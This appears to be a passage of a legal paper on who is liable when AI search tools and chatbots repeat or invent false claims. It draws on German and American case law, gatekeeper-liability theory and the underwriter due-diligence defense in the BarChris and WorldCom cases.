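Three other German courts have considered statements by AI tools. The first, in Frankfurt, rejected an application by plastic surgeons over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that in September 2025 the judges found the overview "ultimately not false" when read in full, though they thought a false overview could be unlawful. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the claim was under competition law, and the concern was that users who find an answer on Google no longer visit the websites of the businesses described in the answer.

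Later that month a Hamburg court ruled on a false claim by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, that a German association received government funding. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), the court held that chatbot operators are liable for publicly accessible false statements.

The third ruling, by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in May 2026, concerned a cosmetic clinic's own chatbot. The clinic's two managing directors are doctors but not specialists. When asked about their qualifications, the chatbot called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and gave them two further specialist titles that do not exist. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from the clinic's own accurate material. The court held that the chatbot was a technical means of communicating with customers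 and that the clinic had enough control over it. The clinic had shown that control after a complaint, when it fixed the problem by adding an instruction to the chatbot and a filter for the word "specialist".

Oxford Law Blogs describes these rulings and the Munich one as converging on operator liability from different branches of law. They agree, at least in principle, that operators are liable for claims their AI fabricates. They give weaker support for liability when an AI accurately relays a third party's misleading claim, because none of them squarely involved that situation. The Berlin ruling does not fit the pattern.

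None of this is settled law. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that the Munich decision is a preliminary injunction, and Google planned to appeal, according to Connor (2026) in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. OLG Hamm allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could then rule on chatbots for the first time. But a clinic's chatbot that describes the clinic's own doctors raises few of the difficulties of a search tool that summarizes third-party websites.

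### Repeating a libel in American law

In the United States, the traditional rule is that someone who repeats a libel is as liable as the person who first published it, even if they name the source. A newspaper that writes "a neighbor says the mayor takes bribes" has published the accusation itself. There are exceptions, such as for fair reports of court proceedings. Under this rule, the operator of an AI system would be the publisher of a claim the system repeats accurately, just as it would be of one the system made up.

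Booksellers, newsstands and libraries have a lighter duty. As distributors, they are liable only if they know or have reason to know that the material is defamatory, since nobody expects a bookseller to read every book. An AI intermediary resembles a distributor in that no employee reads the answer before the user does, but the comparison is rather weak because the AI tool has to process a page's text to summarize it, while a bookseller does not rewrite the books.

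Even a publisher usually has to be at fault to be liable. Many states recognize a "wire service defense", which protects a newspaper that reprints a story from a reputable news agency without checking it, if the newspaper makes no substantial changes and has no reason to doubt the story. An AI intermediary that accurately relays a reputable source could argue for similar protection. Its argument would be weaker for anonymous articles on a platform where anyone can post.

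Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) overrides much of this online. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this also rules out liability as a distributor, so a service keeps its immunity even after a complaint. American law is therefore more lenient than the DSA, under which a host loses its exemption if it knows about illegal content and does nothing.

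The immunity does not cover information that the service helped to create or develop, even in part. Courts commonly ask whether the service made a "material contribution" to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), concerned a website that matched people looking for shared housing. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter listings. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content. The site kept its immunity for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked.

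A fabricated accusation probably fails this test. The accusation makes the answer defamatory, and if no source contains it, the AI tool must have supplied it. The operator could argue that the user's question or the training data contributed, but neither is an obvious "other" provider of a claim that nobody made.

The operator has a much better argument for immunity when the AI relays a claim faithfully. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), locksmiths complained that search engines displayed fraudulent competitors at false addresses. A federal appeals court granted immunity because the false information came from the fraudsters and the search engines had used neutral means to convert it into pins on a map. The operator could likewise describe the lung-pill answer as a conversion of the maker's false claim from one format to another. Section 230's definitions also cover providers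 of software that can "digest" content.

The opposing argument is that a map pin adds little, whereas a language model writes new sentences and selects what to recommend. The articles claimed that the pill was best, but the tool presented that claim as an answer to this user's question. During the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the law's main drafters, have said they do not think it covers generative AI. Those remarks do not bind a court, and they apply better to essays and invented facts than to an accurate summary.

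If the operator's argument succeeds, Section 230 would reverse the traditional rule for answers that accurately repeat a source's false claim, which source matching cannot catch. The operator would be immune for those answers but still exposed to liability for claims its tool invents.

### Invented accusations in American courts

The best-known American cases do not test that argument, because they involve accusations that the AI invented. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it said the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, though he had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

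The Georgia court's reasoning depended heavily on the evidence. According to Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the circumstances did not support Walters's claim that a reasonable reader could have believed the output. Evidence showed which warnings about errors the user had seen, and no one rebutted an expert's account of them. Walters also argued that OpenAI was at fault because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could make things up. The court looked for evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false, and found none.

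Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, got further with his lawsuit against Google in Delaware. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made between August and October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault and a shooting. It also alleges that the tools made up sources. On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case.

The decision is narrow. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the claim could succeed. Google argued only that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that other people received the statements, that Google acted with "actual malice", or that he suffered damage. Google accepted for the purposes of the motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on that. The opinion does not mention Section 230. The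 court left the effect of Google's warnings for later because it had no evidence of what users had seen.

Some of the allegations that helped Starbuck are weak as evidence. He allegedly received output from Google's AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a deliberate political bias. A chatbot that invents criminal records is an unreliable source on its own statistics or design. Adams accepted these "admissions" only as possibilities that the parties can investigate.

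Starbuck's complaints to Google may prove more important. Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice, meaning that the people responsible at Google knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Google's legal department received written complaints on July 31 and August 12, before any of the 22 statements. Nobody at the company reads an AI answer in advance, so a public figure will often need a complaint like this to show that anyone knew. The fault requirement then works much like a duty to act on notice, though no statute imposes one.

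A company that is not a public figure may need to prove only negligence, which could help Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor that sued Google in 2025. The company alleges that an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices, and that customers canceled contracts as a result. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, and the tool seems to have attached accusations against one business to another, a mistake similar to the one in Munich. The parties first disputed whether the case belonged in state or federal court, and by the end of 2025 no court had ruled on whether Google was liable.

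### When the person harmed is the user

Almost all of these claimants were people or businesses that an answer had described. Someone who buys the lung pill because an AI tool recommended it has no claim in defamation, because the answer is not about the buyer. The pill's maker would have little basis for a claim either, since the answer praises its product.

The Hamm case comes closer to protecting users, because a consumer association brought it under the law against misleading commercial practices. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares it with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after traveling, and a tribunal awarded the passenger compensation for negligent misrepresentation. Both companies were describing their own services to potential or existing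 customers, whereas an AI search tool usually describes products that somebody else sells.

In Germany that difference could defeat a lawsuit over the lung pill. The rules that OLG Hamm applied cover only a "commercial act", which is conduct directly connected with promoting the sales of one's own or another's business. The clinic's chatbot ended its answers by offering an appointment. LG Berlin II, by contrast, held that Google's AI texts increased the perfume sellers' sales only as a side effect, because Google had no contract with the sellers and earned nothing from this help. On that reasoning, a consumer association could sue the pill's maker but would probably fail against the AI intermediary. A rival supplement maker suing the intermediary would face a further obstacle, because it does not compete with a search engine. The result might change if the intermediary took a commission on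 each bottle.

An American buyer could try suing for negligence or under consumer protection law. Section 230 is not limited to defamation, so the intermediary could raise the same argument about third-party information. American courts have generally been reluctant to let readers sue publishers over inaccurate books. The buyer would also need proof of the tool's answer, and repeating the question may not reproduce it because, as LG Berlin II noted, these tools generate a new answer each time.

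Even if a court followed Munich and treated the recommendation as the intermediary's own statement, a buyer suing in negligence would still have to show that the intermediary owed its users a duty of care over the truth of what it repeats.

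## Why the law sometimes makes a third party answer for another's lie

The supplement maker paid for the lie about the lung pill, so it is the obvious party to hold responsible. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should also hold liable people who neither committed a wrong nor were its main beneficiaries, but who might have prevented it. It focuses on gatekeepers, who can disrupt a wrong by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant, for example, can refuse to approve a company's false accounts, and the threat of liability gives the accountant a reason to look at them closely.

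The German courts asked whether an AI answer was Google's own statement. Under gatekeeper theory, a third party's responsibility depends on whether it could have stopped the wrong and how burdensome that would have been. An AI intermediary could therefore owe its users a duty to check a claim even if the claim legally remained the maker's statement.

### Borrowed reputations

A gatekeeper may do this job without any threat from the law. An unknown company that wants to sell shares has trouble convincing investors that its figures are accurate, and may lack the time or money to build a reputation. *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (Gilson and Kraakman, 1984) argues that an investment bank has a role whenever such information is costly to verify. The bank expects to sell many other companies' shares, so it has more to lose from vouching for a bad one, and the company in effect rents the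 bank's reputation. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's definition of a gatekeeper as a "reputational intermediary" who assures investors about the quality of what a company tells them.

In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers* (2001), Partnoy objects that a bank may profit by using up its reputation. Suppose it can earn a $5 fee for certifying that a $25 security is worth $50. If the future fees it expects to lose by lying are worth less than $5 today, it makes money from the lie. Gilson and Kraakman had recognized this possibility themselves. Reputation also fails to keep a gatekeeper honest when customers can't tell afterwards whether it did its job. Investors often can't, since a share price may fall for many reasons, including chance.

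Someone who takes the lung pill has even less evidence to judge it by. If their cough clears up, it might have done so anyway, so they may never learn that the trial was invented or lose trust in the AI tool that recommended the pill.

The maker pays the AI intermediary nothing for the use of its good name. The intermediary never agreed to vouch for the pill and may not know that it has. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists gatekeepers' financial dependence on the clients they monitor among the recognized flaws of the system. An intermediary that earns nothing from the maker avoids this conflict of interest, but it also has no fee out of which to pay for a check.

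Gilson and Kraakman divide the cost of information into the costs of acquiring, processing and verifying it. An AI search tool takes over the acquiring and most of the processing. A user who sees those jobs done well may assume that somebody has verified the information too.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman did not want to make every third party liable who could have stopped a wrong. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set:

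- Practicable penalties cannot deter serious misconduct.
- Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to prevent it, or none.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Penalties on the maker would be the best solution if they worked, because it takes no effort to refrain from inventing a trial. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, explain why such penalties often fail online. Wrongdoers may be anonymous, out of reach of the courts or unable to pay for the damage, and people who will never have to pay have little reason to be careful. Promoters are easier to find than people who post anonymous libels, since someone has to collect the customer's payment. But a seller can close one company and open another,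 and few buyers will sue over the price of a bottle.

That low price raises a doubt about whether the misconduct is serious. One wasted bottle is hardly serious, though thousands might be, and a delayed visit to a doctor certainly is. Health and investment claims are therefore much better candidates for gatekeeper liability than a claim about which bicycle is best.

When discussing private incentives, Spier and Van Loo distinguish a platform's users from bystanders. The publishers in the Munich case were bystanders who could not have avoided the false overview by giving up Google, so Google had little commercial reason to protect them, whereas a user who gets bad advice can leave. Polinsky and Shavell used a similar argument against product liability. They argued that buyers pay more for safe products, so sellers have good reason to make them safe even without liability. Spier and Van Loo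 accept this for well-informed buyers of familiar products, but they doubt that it applies to platforms, whose risks users can't see.

Choi (1998), in *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, is more optimistic, arguing that contracts alone should often give certifiers enough incentive to screen products accurately. That argument applies only when someone has contracted to pay for accurate screening. An AI intermediary has no such contract with the maker of the lung pill, and OpenAI, for example, tells its users to check the sources themselves.

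It is harder to say whether promoters can get around a refusal by going elsewhere. A company with false accounts can shop around for a lenient auditor, and it needs only one, because all the investors then rely on that auditor's approval. With AI tools, the user chooses which one to ask, and the forty articles are open to them all. If one AI intermediary refuses to repeat the claim, its users won't get the claim from its tool, even if every competitor repeats it. The maker can still reach other people through other tools, ordinary search results and advertisements. One intermediary's refusal therefore reduces the harm roughly in proportion to its share of users, whereas a single strict auditor may achieve nothing. Some users might switch to a tool that answers more freely, which is a reason to apply any duty to all the large operators.

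An AI intermediary is less able than an auditor to recognize what it should refuse. Zittrain describes Kraakman's distinction between bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to monitor and influence what they do. Accountants and lawyers are chaperones, and can ask to see the trial report and resign if nobody produces it. An AI intermediary has no relationship with the pill's maker and sees only what the maker and others have published.

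In 2006, Zittrain doubted that online services could easily judge the truth of everything that passed through them. Spier and Van Loo argue that automated monitoring has since made prevention feasible for platforms. Unlike the staff of an early bulletin board, who could not read every post, an AI tool can read every page it cites. But even a close reading of the forty articles would not reveal that the trial never took place. The tool would have to check other sources, and whether the law should require that depends on what the search would cost and how often it would give the wrong answer.

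### When a check is worth its cost

For a single claim, "reasonable cost" can be written as an inequality. A check is worth making if

p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·L

Here p is the share of such claims that are false, d is the share of false claims that the check detects, and H is the harm done when the tool repeats a false claim. The cost of the check is c, f is the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects, and L is the loss when the tool withholds a true claim. The left side is the harm that the check prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check plus the loss from false alarms. Kraakman's framework also counts the costs of gatekeeping to innocent third parties, such as an honest supplement maker whose product disappears from the answer.

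Suppose that 5% of claims are false, and that a check costing 2 cents per claim catches 80% of them. The check also rejects 5% of true claims, at a loss of $10 each. If a false claim does $40 of harm on average, the check prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × $40 = $1.60 of harm per claim. It costs $0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05 × $10, or about $0.50, so it is well worth running. If the average harm is $5, the check prevents only $0.20 of harm per claim and is not worth running. It breaks even when the average harm is about $12.40.

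These numbers are invented, but they show which quantities matter. The check accounts for only 4% of the total cost, and false alarms account for the rest. Making the check cheaper would therefore achieve almost nothing, whereas cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would lower the break-even harm to about $2.90. More than half of the claims this check rejects are true, because true claims are much more common than false ones. The check is still worth making at $40, although the honest firms it excludes may object.

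The result also depends on the share of false claims. The harm would have to exceed $64 to justify the check if only 1% of claims were false, but only $1.60 if 30% were. This favors a duty that varies with the kind of claim and the kind of source, since a clinical trial mentioned only in anonymous "top ten" articles is far more likely to be fictitious than one described by a hospital. Nobody has measured p for AI answers in general.

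A tool could also repeat the claim and add a note that it found no independent evidence of the trial, which is milder than withholding the claim. If the note cost an honest maker only $1, the check would be worthwhile even at $5 of harm, provided the note prevented at least a third of the harm that withholding the claim would.

### The dispute over negligence and strict liability

A court applying negligence would in effect use this inequality, holding the AI intermediary liable if it had skipped a check worth making. To do that well, the court would need at least rough estimates of all six quantities, several of which only the operator is likely to know.

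*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani 2002) explains why economists have usually preferred strict liability for people who cause harm themselves. The court needs to establish only the harm, and the defendant, who knows the cost of precautions best, decides which ones to take. Strict liability also gives a business a reason to do less of an activity that is harmful even when done carefully.

Partnoy wants strict liability for financial gatekeepers too. American securities law lets many of them avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. Partnoy argues that they therefore spend heavily on procedures that support this defense, and later on lawsuits about whether they followed those procedures, while frauds still get through. Tuch also reports the concern that gatekeepers may try harder to avoid liability than to prevent wrongdoing. An AI intermediary might do the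 same under a negligence rule, for example by keeping perfect records of source matching, even though such matching would never have caught the lie about the lung pill.

Partnoy would abolish the defense. Each gatekeeper would agree in advance to pay a disclosed percentage of whatever the company later paid investors for fraud. The law would set a minimum, such as the gatekeeper's fee or a share between 1% and 5%. If the company settled for $50 million, a gatekeeper that had agreed to 10% would pay $5 million, however careful it had been.

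Coffee's rival proposal of 2004 would, according to Partnoy (2004) in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, turn gatekeepers other than lawyers into insurers. Their liability would be capped at a multiple of the highest annual revenue they had recently received from the client. If that revenue were $2 million and the multiple were ten, the gatekeeper would pay at most $20 million. Partnoy sees the main difference between the proposals as one between contract and regulation. Investors could learn something from a negotiated percentage, because a bank that accepted 30% would presumably be more confident in the company than one that insisted on the minimum. Under Coffee's plan, the gatekeeper has less to negotiate, and one enormous fraud is less likely to bankrupt it.

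Both proposals make gatekeepers pay for some frauds that no reasonable investigation would have found. Hamdani argues instead, in a 2002 article, that third-party liability is meant to prevent other people's misconduct, so third parties should not have to pay for harm they cannot prevent. In the numerical example, the check misses one false claim in five. Users bear those losses under negligence, while strict liability shifts them to the operator.

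One argument for shifting the loss to the operator is that it can spread the cost over millions of users, whereas a sick buyer cannot. *Beware of the Watchdog* raises a fairness objection, questioning why the law should target intermediaries instead of the people who did the wrong. The objection is stronger against strict liability than against negligence, because a negligent gatekeeper has done something wrong itself.

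### When honest clients leave first

Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, identifies a further danger. Gatekeepers that face more liability will charge more for their services. If some clients intend to break the law and others don't, the higher price may drive out only the law-abiding ones.

For example, suppose an audit firm has 100 clients, ten of which are frauds, and each audit costs it $5,000. Under strict liability, the firm must pay $100,000 for every fraud, or $1 million in total. It can't tell which clients are frauds, so it charges each one $15,000 to cover the audit and an equal share of the liability. Of the 90 honest clients, 30 would pay at most $12,000 for an audit, 30 would pay up to $16,000, and 30 would pay up to $25,000.

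At $15,000, the clients with the $12,000 limit leave. The same $1 million is now spread over 70 clients, so the price rises to about $19,300 and those with the $16,000 limit leave too. With 40 clients left, the price is $30,000, which is too high for the remaining honest ones. Each fraud expects to make $150,000 from its false accounts, so the ten frauds stay even when the price reaches $105,000.

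The outcome is different if the firm can detect fraud. Suppose an investigation costing $1,000 per applicant identifies eight of the ten frauds and never rejects an honest company. The firm then has 92 clients and only $200,000 of damages to spread among them. It can charge about $8,300, and every honest client stays. Hamdani's tradeoff is that liability raises prices but also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients. The case for liability gets stronger as gatekeepers get better at telling honest clients from fraudulent ones.

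### A gatekeeper that can only leave things out

The AI intermediary charges promoters nothing for a place in the answer's text, so its price cannot drive honest promoters away. The proposals designed for finance could also leave the intermediary owing nothing. Coffee's cap is a multiple of the fee, which is zero here. Partnoy's percentage applies to what the wrongdoer actually pays, which is also zero if the pill's maker has disappeared.

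An intermediary that cannot raise its price can still respond to liability by excluding material. Hamdani's 2002 article gives the example of Yale University, which blocked the music-sharing service Napster on its network after the band Metallica sued the university. The students got most of the benefit from what they downloaded, while Yale faced the legal risk. Hamdani argues that strict liability for the full harm would make an intermediary like Yale block too much, because others bear part of the loss when it blocks lawful material. An auction site is less likely to block too much, since it earns a fee on each sale and loses money whenever it removes a legitimate item.

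An AI intermediary is closer to Yale. If it leaves out a true claim about a supplement, the honest maker loses a sale and the user loses useful information, but the user will probably come back tomorrow. Suppose that of the $10 loss in the earlier example, only 10 cents falls on the intermediary. With $40 of harm from each false claim, its choices would have these average costs per claim:

| Policy | Cost to intermediary: no liability | Cost to intermediary: negligence | Cost to intermediary: strict liability | Cost to everyone |
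|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat claims unchecked | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Check, and withhold those that fail | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.42 | $0.90 |
| Leave out all such claims | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $9.50 |

Everyone together is best off when the intermediary checks claims, but without liability it saves money by repeating them unchecked. Under a negligence rule it checks, because a reasonable check frees it from paying for the lies it misses. Under strict liability it must pay for those lies, at an average of 40 cents per claim, so its cheapest policy is to stop repeating such claims, which is by far the worst result for everyone else.

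This is a strong argument for negligence if the intermediary loses so little from an omission. If it lost more than about 47 cents each time it left out a true claim, perhaps because users abandoned a tool that would not discuss supplements, it would check under strict liability too. Hamdani also considers combining strict liability with reduced penalties. Damages set at 10% of the harm would make checking the cheapest policy in this example, but the method works only if the intermediary loses something with each item it screens out. If it loses nothing, even a small penalty makes omission the better choice for it.

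The table's figures are also based on every injured user recovering full damages. If only one in a hundred did, repeating claims unchecked would cost the intermediary 2 cents per claim under either rule, slightly less than checking them. The difficulty of proving what an AI tool told a particular user could therefore matter more than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

Firms that an AI intermediary omits have little say in that decision. Laidlaw criticizes traditional gatekeeper theory for treating the people a gatekeeper controls mainly as potential wrongdoers and paying little attention to their rights, including freedom of expression. An audit client can at least give the auditor more documents or offer a higher fee, but an honest supplement maker has no contract with the AI intermediary and may never find out that its product was left out.

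Honest firms may even be the first to disappear, as they were in the audit example. Suppose an intermediary worried about liability repeats a product claim only when several websites support it. The lung pill would pass because its maker has bought forty articles, while a small company with a real trial but only one web page would fail. Checking for the trial in a public register would be fairer. A company that has run a trial can register it at little extra cost, but the pill's maker would have to file false details with an outside body, which is riskier than buying another article.

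## How the underwriter's due-diligence defense works

A negligence rule for AI intermediaries would need a standard of reasonable checking. American securities law has applied one to investment banks since 1933. It covers situations much like that of the lung pill, in which a seller supplies false information and a better-known business passes it on to the public.

A company that raises money by selling shares or bonds to the public usually hires investment banks as underwriters. In a "firm commitment" arrangement, the banks buy the securities, resell them to investors and keep any they can't sell. The company must first file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, its finances and its plans for the money.

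Underwriters can read a company's contracts and question its treasurer, which investors cannot do, and they have this access when the company badly wants their help. According to the federal judge Cote (2004), in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, Congress believed this position let underwriters discover the important facts and force the company to disclose them. Congress made underwriters liable so that they would do this, but it rejected the idea that they should insure investors against every false prospectus.

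### Who can escape liability

The main rule is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*). It lets buyers sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or omitted a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Buyers can sue the company, everyone who signed the statement, the directors, the underwriters, and experts such as accountants who agreed to be named as certifying part of it. They do not have to prove fraud, and most do not have to show that they relied on the false statement.

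The company is strictly liable, so it cannot defend itself by proving that it was careful. Everyone else has the due-diligence defense. For most of the registration statement, an underwriter must prove that it made a reasonable investigation and that it then had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, that the statement was true and complete. The test of reasonableness is what a "prudent man in the management of his own property" would require. The defense depends on what the underwriter knew when the statement took effect, so later events can't be held against it, but a check that was already out of date by then may not help it.

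The underwriter bears the burden of proof, and it knows what it checked. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person would have to prove that the underwriter was careless. Someone misled by an AI tool would find that particularly hard, since users cannot see what checks the tool made.

Section 11 also differs from ordinary negligence when a check would have been useless. Cote explains that an underwriter escapes liability if it investigated reasonably, even if it missed the fraud. Without a reasonable investigation it has no defense, even if a proper one would have found nothing, because nobody can know what it would have turned up. If the same rule applied to the lung pill, an AI intermediary that never looked for the trial could not excuse itself by arguing that trial registers are incomplete.

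### A lighter test for experts and official documents

The test is easier to meet for parts of the document that an expert has certified, such as audited accounts. An underwriter needs to show only that it did not believe, and had no reasonable ground to believe, that these parts were untrue or misrepresented what the expert had said. It does not have to investigate them. The same test applies to statements by officials and extracts from public documents. Checking that all these parts match their sources is almost enough, as long as the underwriter has no reason to doubt the sources.

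An auditor's work qualifies only if it is an audit opinion that appears in the registration statement with the auditor's consent. A "comfort letter", in which the auditor tells the banks that it has reviewed the company's unaudited quarterly figures and noticed nothing wrong, does not qualify. A review is much less thorough than an audit, so the banks still have to make a reasonable investigation of those figures.

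An expert who consents also becomes liable for the part they certified, which gives investors someone else to sue. No expert has accepted such liability for the trial cited for the lung pill. Even when a promoter quotes a real scientist, the scientist may not have agreed to be named and is unlikely to owe the buyer anything if the claim is wrong.

Section 12(a)(2) of the same Act applies to people who sell securities using a misleading prospectus or conversation. The seller avoids liability by proving that it did not know of the falsehood and could not have known of it "in the exercise of reasonable care". Cote describes this defense as less demanding than Section 11's, and it has no separate test for experts. Legal commentators disagree about whether a careless seller is liable if reasonable care would not have revealed the falsehood. The words "could not have known" seem to favor the seller,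 so the choice between this wording and Section 11's would matter to anyone drafting a similar duty for AI.

### What an underwriter can owe

Damages under Section 11 are based on the fall in the security's value. An investor who paid $1,000 for a bond that is worth $400 at the time of the lawsuit can claim $600. If the bank proves that $150 of the fall was not caused by the false statement, the claim drops to $450.

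The law also caps each underwriter's total damages at the public offering price of the securities it underwrote. A bank that underwrote $20 million of a $100 million issue could therefore owe at most $20 million. The cap does not depend on the bank's fee, which may be a small fraction of that price. It does not protect a bank that knowingly took from the company a special benefit that the other underwriters did not share.

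### Bowling alleys and the treasurer's word

The first major ruling on the defense was *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (McLean, 1968). BarChris built bowling alleys, and its sales rose from about $800,000 in 1956 to more than $8 million in 1960. It had to pay for construction long before it received the full price, so it constantly needed cash. In May 1961 it sold bonds through eight underwriters led by the investment bank Drexel. It filed for bankruptcy in October 1962, and buyers of the bonds sued. These were some of the errors that the judge, Edward McLean, found in the prospectus:

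| Item | In the prospectus | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled orders, March 31, 1961 | $6,905,000 | $2,415,000 |
| Sales, first quarter of 1961 | $2,138,455 | $1,618,645 |
| Gross profit, first quarter of 1961 | $483,121 | $252,366 |
| Unpaid loans from the company's officers | Not disclosed | $386,615 |

McLean did not consider every error material. The prospectus overstated 1960 sales by $653,900, or about 8%, but sales had more than doubled that year even on the correct figures, and people buying speculative bonds for the company's growth would not have cared about the difference.

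Coleman, a Drexel partner, read the reports of BarChris's two big competitors, obtained a credit report, and received favorable replies from BarChris's banks and its main source of finance. In March 1961 he and the underwriters' lawyer, Ballard, attended three long meetings about the prospectus. Ballard insisted that the figure for unfilled orders be "hard and fast" and not "puffy", and BarChris's treasurer, Kircher, agreed. Kircher also told them that the company operated no alleys itself, built none without a customer's contract, and had repaid its officers' loans. The first two answers were false, and the officers lent the company more money in April.

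These were good questions, but hardly anyone checked the answers. Ballard sent a junior lawyer to BarChris's office for one day, mostly to read the minutes of directors' meetings. The lawyer also asked for the major contracts but could later remember seeing only an insurance policy. Nobody examined the customer contracts behind the figure for orders. The company had not written up the minutes of several executive committee meetings, and Kircher said those meetings had dealt with routine matters. His own notes would have shown that the committee had discussed customers who were not paying and twelve alleys that had no buyers. Ballard knew from experience that such minutes could be extremely important but didn't insist on seeing them.

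When the sale closed, Ballard's firm gave the underwriters a formal opinion stating that the prospectus accurately reflected the information the firm had received, and that the firm had not otherwise verified it. McLean held that this source matching was not enough, and that a reasonable investigation required more than "mere accurate reporting" of what the company told the underwriters.

McLean gave two reasons. First, the company's officers wanted the underwriters to sell the bonds, so their statements might be self-serving or, as in this case, deliberately false. Second, if underwriters could take the officers' word, making the underwriters liable would give investors no extra protection. The second reason is also an argument against letting an AI intermediary escape liability through source matching alone.

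The underwriters also argued that the prospectus was the company's document, not theirs. McLean replied that the Act makes no such distinction. The Munich and Berlin courts disagreed about whether an AI answer was Google's own statement. The equivalent question did not matter in *BarChris* because Congress had already made underwriters responsible for the company's words, but no comparable statute covers AI search.

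McLean declined to set a fixed rule for how much checking is enough. He came closest when discussing Grant, the company's lawyer and also a director, who argued that the plaintiffs were in effect demanding an independent audit. McLean agreed that an audit would be too much to ask, but considered it reasonable to require a check of "matters easily verifiable", such as reading the contracts. The seven other underwriters had relied on Drexel and its lawyers, and they lost their defense along with Drexel.

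Some defendants argued that the lawyers who prepared the prospectus were experts, which would have put the whole document under the lighter test. McLean accepted only the auditor as an expert, and only for the 1960 accounts it had certified. Some of those figures contained material errors, but the underwriters were not liable for them because they had no reason to doubt the audit. One error arose because the accountant had not realized that Heavenly Lanes and Capitol Lanes were two names for the same alley, which BarChris had counted as sold but still owned.

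### A cost ratio that looked too good

*WorldCom* raised the question of when underwriters have reason to doubt an audit. WorldCom, one of the world's largest telecommunications companies, sold about $5 billion of bonds in May 2000. A year later it sold $11.9 billion more, which was then the largest public debt offering in American history. Its biggest expense was "line costs", mostly payments to other companies for carrying its traffic. In April 2001 its managers secretly recorded $771 million of first-quarter line costs as investments instead of expenses. After the fraud came to light in 2002, WorldCom went bankrupt. Its corrected accounts showed a deficit of about $20 billion instead of net equity of about $50 billion.

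The auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the annual accounts for 1999 and 2000, so the banks argued that the lighter test applied to those figures. The investors replied that WorldCom's line costs were suspiciously low. They were 43% of revenue in 1999, while the investors' expert calculated 46.8% for AT&T and 53.2% for Sprint. On revenue of $40 billion, roughly what WorldCom forecast for 2001, the gap of 3.8 percentage points with AT&T is worth about $1.5 billion a year. Such an advantage in a fiercely competitive industry could mean that the company is unusually efficient or that its figures are wrong.

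The banks argued that an audited figure could never be a red flag, and that they had a duty to investigate only if they had "clear and direct notice" of an accounting problem. They also argued that the ratios were public and nobody else had announced a suspicion of fraud. Cote rejected all three arguments. The warning came from comparing the audited figure with information from competitors, and the banks were supposed to apply their expertise to public information. A red flag is anything that would make a defendant lose confidence in the figures, whether or not it points to fraud. A bank that sees one must investigate, even if the accounts have been audited. If the answers do not satisfy the bank, it must demand disclosure, withdraw from the sale or accept the risk of liability.

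The court ruled only that a jury could reasonably find that the ratio was a red flag. The banks argued that the expert's figures for AT&T and Sprint included the costs of running their own lines, while WorldCom's figure covered only payments to others. If so, the gap may have meant very little. The parties also disputed whether WorldCom's accounts were materially false before 2001, so the 1999 ratio may have been a warning about figures that were substantially correct.

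Cote rejected one proposed red flag. WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed heavily against WorldCom shares and faced ruin if their price fell. The banks knew this, but it gave Ebbers only a motive to inflate the accounts. The investors had not shown that the banks had reason to think he was dishonest. But in *BarChris*, the officers' interest in the sale was a good reason not to take their word. The two rulings are consistent because an auditor had approved WorldCom's annual figures, while nobody independent had confirmed Kircher's answers. The lung pill's maker is in Kircher's position, so its interest in sales is enough reason to check what it says about a trial.

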